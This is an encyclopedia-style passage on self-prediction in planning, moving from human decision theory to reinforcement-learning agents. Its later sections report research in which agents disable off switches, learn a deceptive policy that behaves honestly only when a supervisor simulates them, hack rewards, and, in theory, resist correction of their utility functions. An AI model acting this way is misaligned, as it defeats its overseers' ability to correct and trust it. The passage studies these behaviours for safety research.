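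A naive planner assumes that she can follow any path through her future choices, and she starts on the best one. This assumption is false whenever she will later no longer want to carry out her plan. A naive Ulysses, for example, sails to the Sirens unrestrained, expecting to hear them and continue home, but once he hears them he wants to stay, and he never leaves their island.

A sophisticated planner works backwards, predicting her final choice and then using that prediction to make the earlier ones. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, and a sophisticated Procrastinate declines. This method relies on the prediction being right, and a planner may not find out when it is wrong. If Procrastinate always declines, for example, she will never learn that she has become reliable.

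A resolute planner sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. Resolute planning doesn't help Ulysses, because the song changes what he wants. Its defenders, including Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, have a different kind of case in mind. Suppose you hold one of 100 numbered lottery tickets. Tickets 35 to 100 win nothing. If yours is one of the first 34, you can take either $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 unless your ticket is number 1. Before the draw, you might prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, as many people do. But once you learn that your ticket is among the first 34, you might prefer the certain $2,400.

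With these preferences, a naive planner intends to gamble and then takes the $2,400. A sophisticated planner foresees this and might pay someone to hold her to the gamble. A resolute planner gambles as planned and pays nothing. Critics ask what it would mean for the resolute planner to choose against her preference at the time. If she cares about keeping to her plans, that should already count among her preferences, so she is choosing what she likes best.

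The encyclopedia places Levi with the sophisticated planners. Theorists often turn a tree of successive choices into a list of strategies, each specifying an act for every choice point, and treat choosing from the list as equivalent to choosing step by step. Levi holds that the strong thesis rules out this equivalence. The reason seems to be that the list makes later acts part of the planner's present options, so she can't have credences in them, although she can in the tree. For Procrastinate, accepting belongs to the best strategy on the list, but in the tree it is worth only 10*p*.

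This matters to Levi because Peter Hammond used the equivalence to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thinks that people with conflicting values may reasonably leave some options unranked, and he can resist Hammond's conclusion by denying the equivalence.

But Levi doesn't need the strong thesis to distinguish the list from the tree in these examples. "Sail unrestrained, then go home" isn't open to Ulysses, because nothing he decides now will make him leave the island, and someone who assigns credences to all her options can accept this. The strong thesis would make a difference for a planner who is sure to carry out whatever she plans, but it is hard to see what she would get wrong by choosing from the list.

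Real planners can't look at every later choice. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers decision trees that an agent cuts short because her rationality is limited. Where she cuts a branch, she uses a subjective evaluation, as chess programs do, instead of working out the consequences. How good a chess position is for a player depends on how well she will play from there, so even this kind of evaluation includes a forecast of her own choices.

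### When a forecast becomes an excuse

White (2021), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks when it is responsible to plan around your own faults. Suppose it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but your past calls suggest that you will say something cruel. An email would disappoint her but hurt her less. White thinks it is permissible to send the email. Marušić would object that you treat your cruelty as if it weren't up to you when you predict it. White replies that you are only admitting that a decision you make now won't settle what you say later, and that you will still be responsible for what you say.

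Pierre uses a forecast less responsibly. A friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. An expected-value calculation could support Pierre's choice as easily as it supports the email.

White distinguishes the two cases with an "anti-opportunism constraint". If you expect to fail at the best course of action, you may choose the second best, but only for reasons that don't also favour it over the best. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call, but not to a kind one. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now rather than pointlessly later, but it is also a reason to tell it rather than keep it, and his duty to his friend already outweighs that reason.

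The constraint can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that accepting also means a dull meeting with the student today, which lowers the value of accepting by 2. Accepting and writing the review is still best, at 8, compared with 6 for declining and −2 for accepting and not writing. If her credence that she would write the review is 0.7, accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so the simple calculation favors declining. But she would have to attend the meeting if she were reliable, so on White's view she can't count avoiding it as a reason to decline. With the meeting left out of the calculation, accepting is worth 7 and declining 6, so she should accept. If her credence were only 0.5, accepting would be worth 5 even with the meeting left out, and the student's interests alone would justify declining.

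The constraint therefore sometimes requires people to do what they expect to be worse overall. White accepts this because he thinks people shouldn't treat their own faults as an opportunity. His example of Pierre may seem stronger than it is, because readers may doubt the forecast. If Pierre kept quiet today, he might also keep quiet tomorrow.

White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking. She keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her $10. The constraint allows this, since saving $10 doesn't conflict with quitting. But throwing the pack away would make her less likely to relapse. White suggests that she should perhaps ignore or discount the $10, though he concedes that an ordinary expected-value calculation might give the same answer. To give that answer, the calculation has to use two forecasts of relapse,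 one for keeping the pack and one for throwing it away, because treating her chance of relapsing as fixed would leave out the benefit of throwing it away.

### SARSA and Q-learning

Programs that learn from rewards also have to make assumptions about their later acts. Many of them learn a value Q(*s*, *a*) for each act *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the program does *a* and then carries on. After each act, the program receives a reward *r*, reaches a new state *s*′, and moves Q(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards a target. Two standard methods use different targets:

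- **SARSA:** *r* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the act the program actually takes next
- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all the acts available in *s*′

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the best next act is worth −5, but one time in ten the program slips and does something worth −100. If we ignore *r* and γ, SARSA's estimate averages 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−100) = −14.5, while Q-learning's is −5. SARSA's estimate is right if the program keeps slipping, and Q-learning's if the slips stop.

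Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the difference with a program that walks across a grid beside a cliff. The program loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off, which also sends it back to the start. It moves at random one time in ten to explore. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, and occasionally falls off. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge and loses fewer points during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up with the shortest route.

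Q-learning resembles the naive planner, since it values each act as if the program would choose perfectly from then on. SARSA and Self-AIXI resemble the sophisticated planner. Self-AIXI predicts its later acts with a learned model of its own policy. SARSA doesn't need such a model, because slips affect its average in proportion to how often they happen. SARSA also uses no probability for the act it is now choosing, so Levi could accept it.

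### Whisky, gold and off switches

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) tested what happens when an act makes a program's later choices worse. The program could walk to a gold coin worth 50 points and drink whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking made it move at random 90% of the time, so it took much longer to reach the gold. A deep-learning program trained with Q-learning drank the whisky, while the same program with SARSA's update learned to avoid it and earned more.

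The Q-learning program drinks the whisky because it values the state after drinking as if it would then walk straight to the gold. Leike and colleagues noted that it would also quickly learn to avoid the whisky if its targets included the rewards from three actual steps instead of one.

They explained the result by saying that SARSA is "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy the program is following, while Q-learning learns about the best policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the right distinction. When something changes a program's acts, SARSA can use either the next act its policy selects or the next act the program carries out. They call these versions virtual and empirical SARSA. Both are on-policy, but only the empirical version avoids the whisky.

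They also tested a program that a supervisor might interrupt unless the program first disabled its off switch. Another test used evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward.

| Method | What it assumes about later acts | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | They will be the best available | Yes | No |
| Virtual SARSA | They will be the ones its policy selects | Yes | No |
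| Empirical SARSA | They will be like those it has carried out | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing about single acts | No | Yes |

No method does well in both tests. A program that ignores changes to its later acts will damage itself, but it has no reason to resist interruption. The first two assumptions are false when the program is drunk or a supervisor intervenes. Empirical SARSA's assumption is false when conditions change after training, for example if the supervisor who used to correct the program is gone. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning could do well in both tests if a designer made it treat drunkenness as a fact about the world and interruption as a change to its acts.

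Another of their experiments separates the last two methods. A program chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation, and then whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the rewards. The reward for honest work is 2 for real and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either case. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the program's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the program gets a reward of −3.

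- Q-learning and virtual SARSA choose the real task, try to exploit the flaw, and get −3.
- Empirical SARSA learns that its real tasks end badly, so it chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there, for 1.
- Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task, for 3.

Empirical SARSA treats its present act as a free choice and its later acts as facts to predict, which is how Levi thinks a person should plan. Here it gets less reward than the 2 it could have got by choosing the real task and having a policy of working honestly in both settings. It misses this because, when it chooses how to act in the simulation, it ignores how that choice affects whether the supervisor aborts its real tasks. Evolution strategies choose a whole policy at once, which brings more reward when someone else responds to the whole policy. But the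 policy they find is deceptive, and Langlois and Everitt argue that the lower-scoring Q-learning may be preferable because it makes the flaw in the rewards obvious.

They also show that empirical SARSA sometimes has no policy to settle on, because any policy it adopted would make a different act look better. The traveller in Death in Damascus has the same problem when she tries to settle on a city.

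Language models now do well at the whisky test without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grid and a list of possible moves, without explaining the rewards. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45. These scores don't show that the models predicted how the whisky would affect them, since one model scored well in the off-switch test only because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. The model that scored 47.9, above the estimated maximum, may have sometimes drunk the whisky and reached the gold anyway.

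A model that has read about alcohol may also recognize the danger from the name "whisky". *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) avoids this problem by describing the whisky to the agent only as an "item" worth 5 points, so the agent has to learn from experience that taking it makes its later moves random.

### Agents that can change their own policy

Whisky changes a program's later acts by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider agents that can deliberately rewrite the policy or the utility function that will guide them. They compare three ways for such an agent to value its future:

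- A **hedonistic** agent judges later events by the utility function it will have then.
- An **ignorant** agent judges them by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose its later acts.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later acts from the policy it will have by then.

In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Suppose it expects to win 60% of its games if it leaves itself alone, and 10% if it makes the change, because it will then stop trying. If its present utility is the share of games it wins, the three kinds of agent value the choices as follows:

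| Agent | Leave itself alone | Make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, so it is indifferent to the change and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change to policies that are equally good by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches.

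The realistic agent plans as the sophisticated Ulysses does. Ulysses predicts his later choices from the desires he will have on the island, but judges the result by the desires he has now. The proof assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, so the proof doesn't cover a program that hasn't yet learned those effects.

Even an agent that predicts itself correctly may judge its future by the wrong standard. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns its values, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns them. It may also stop exploring, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.
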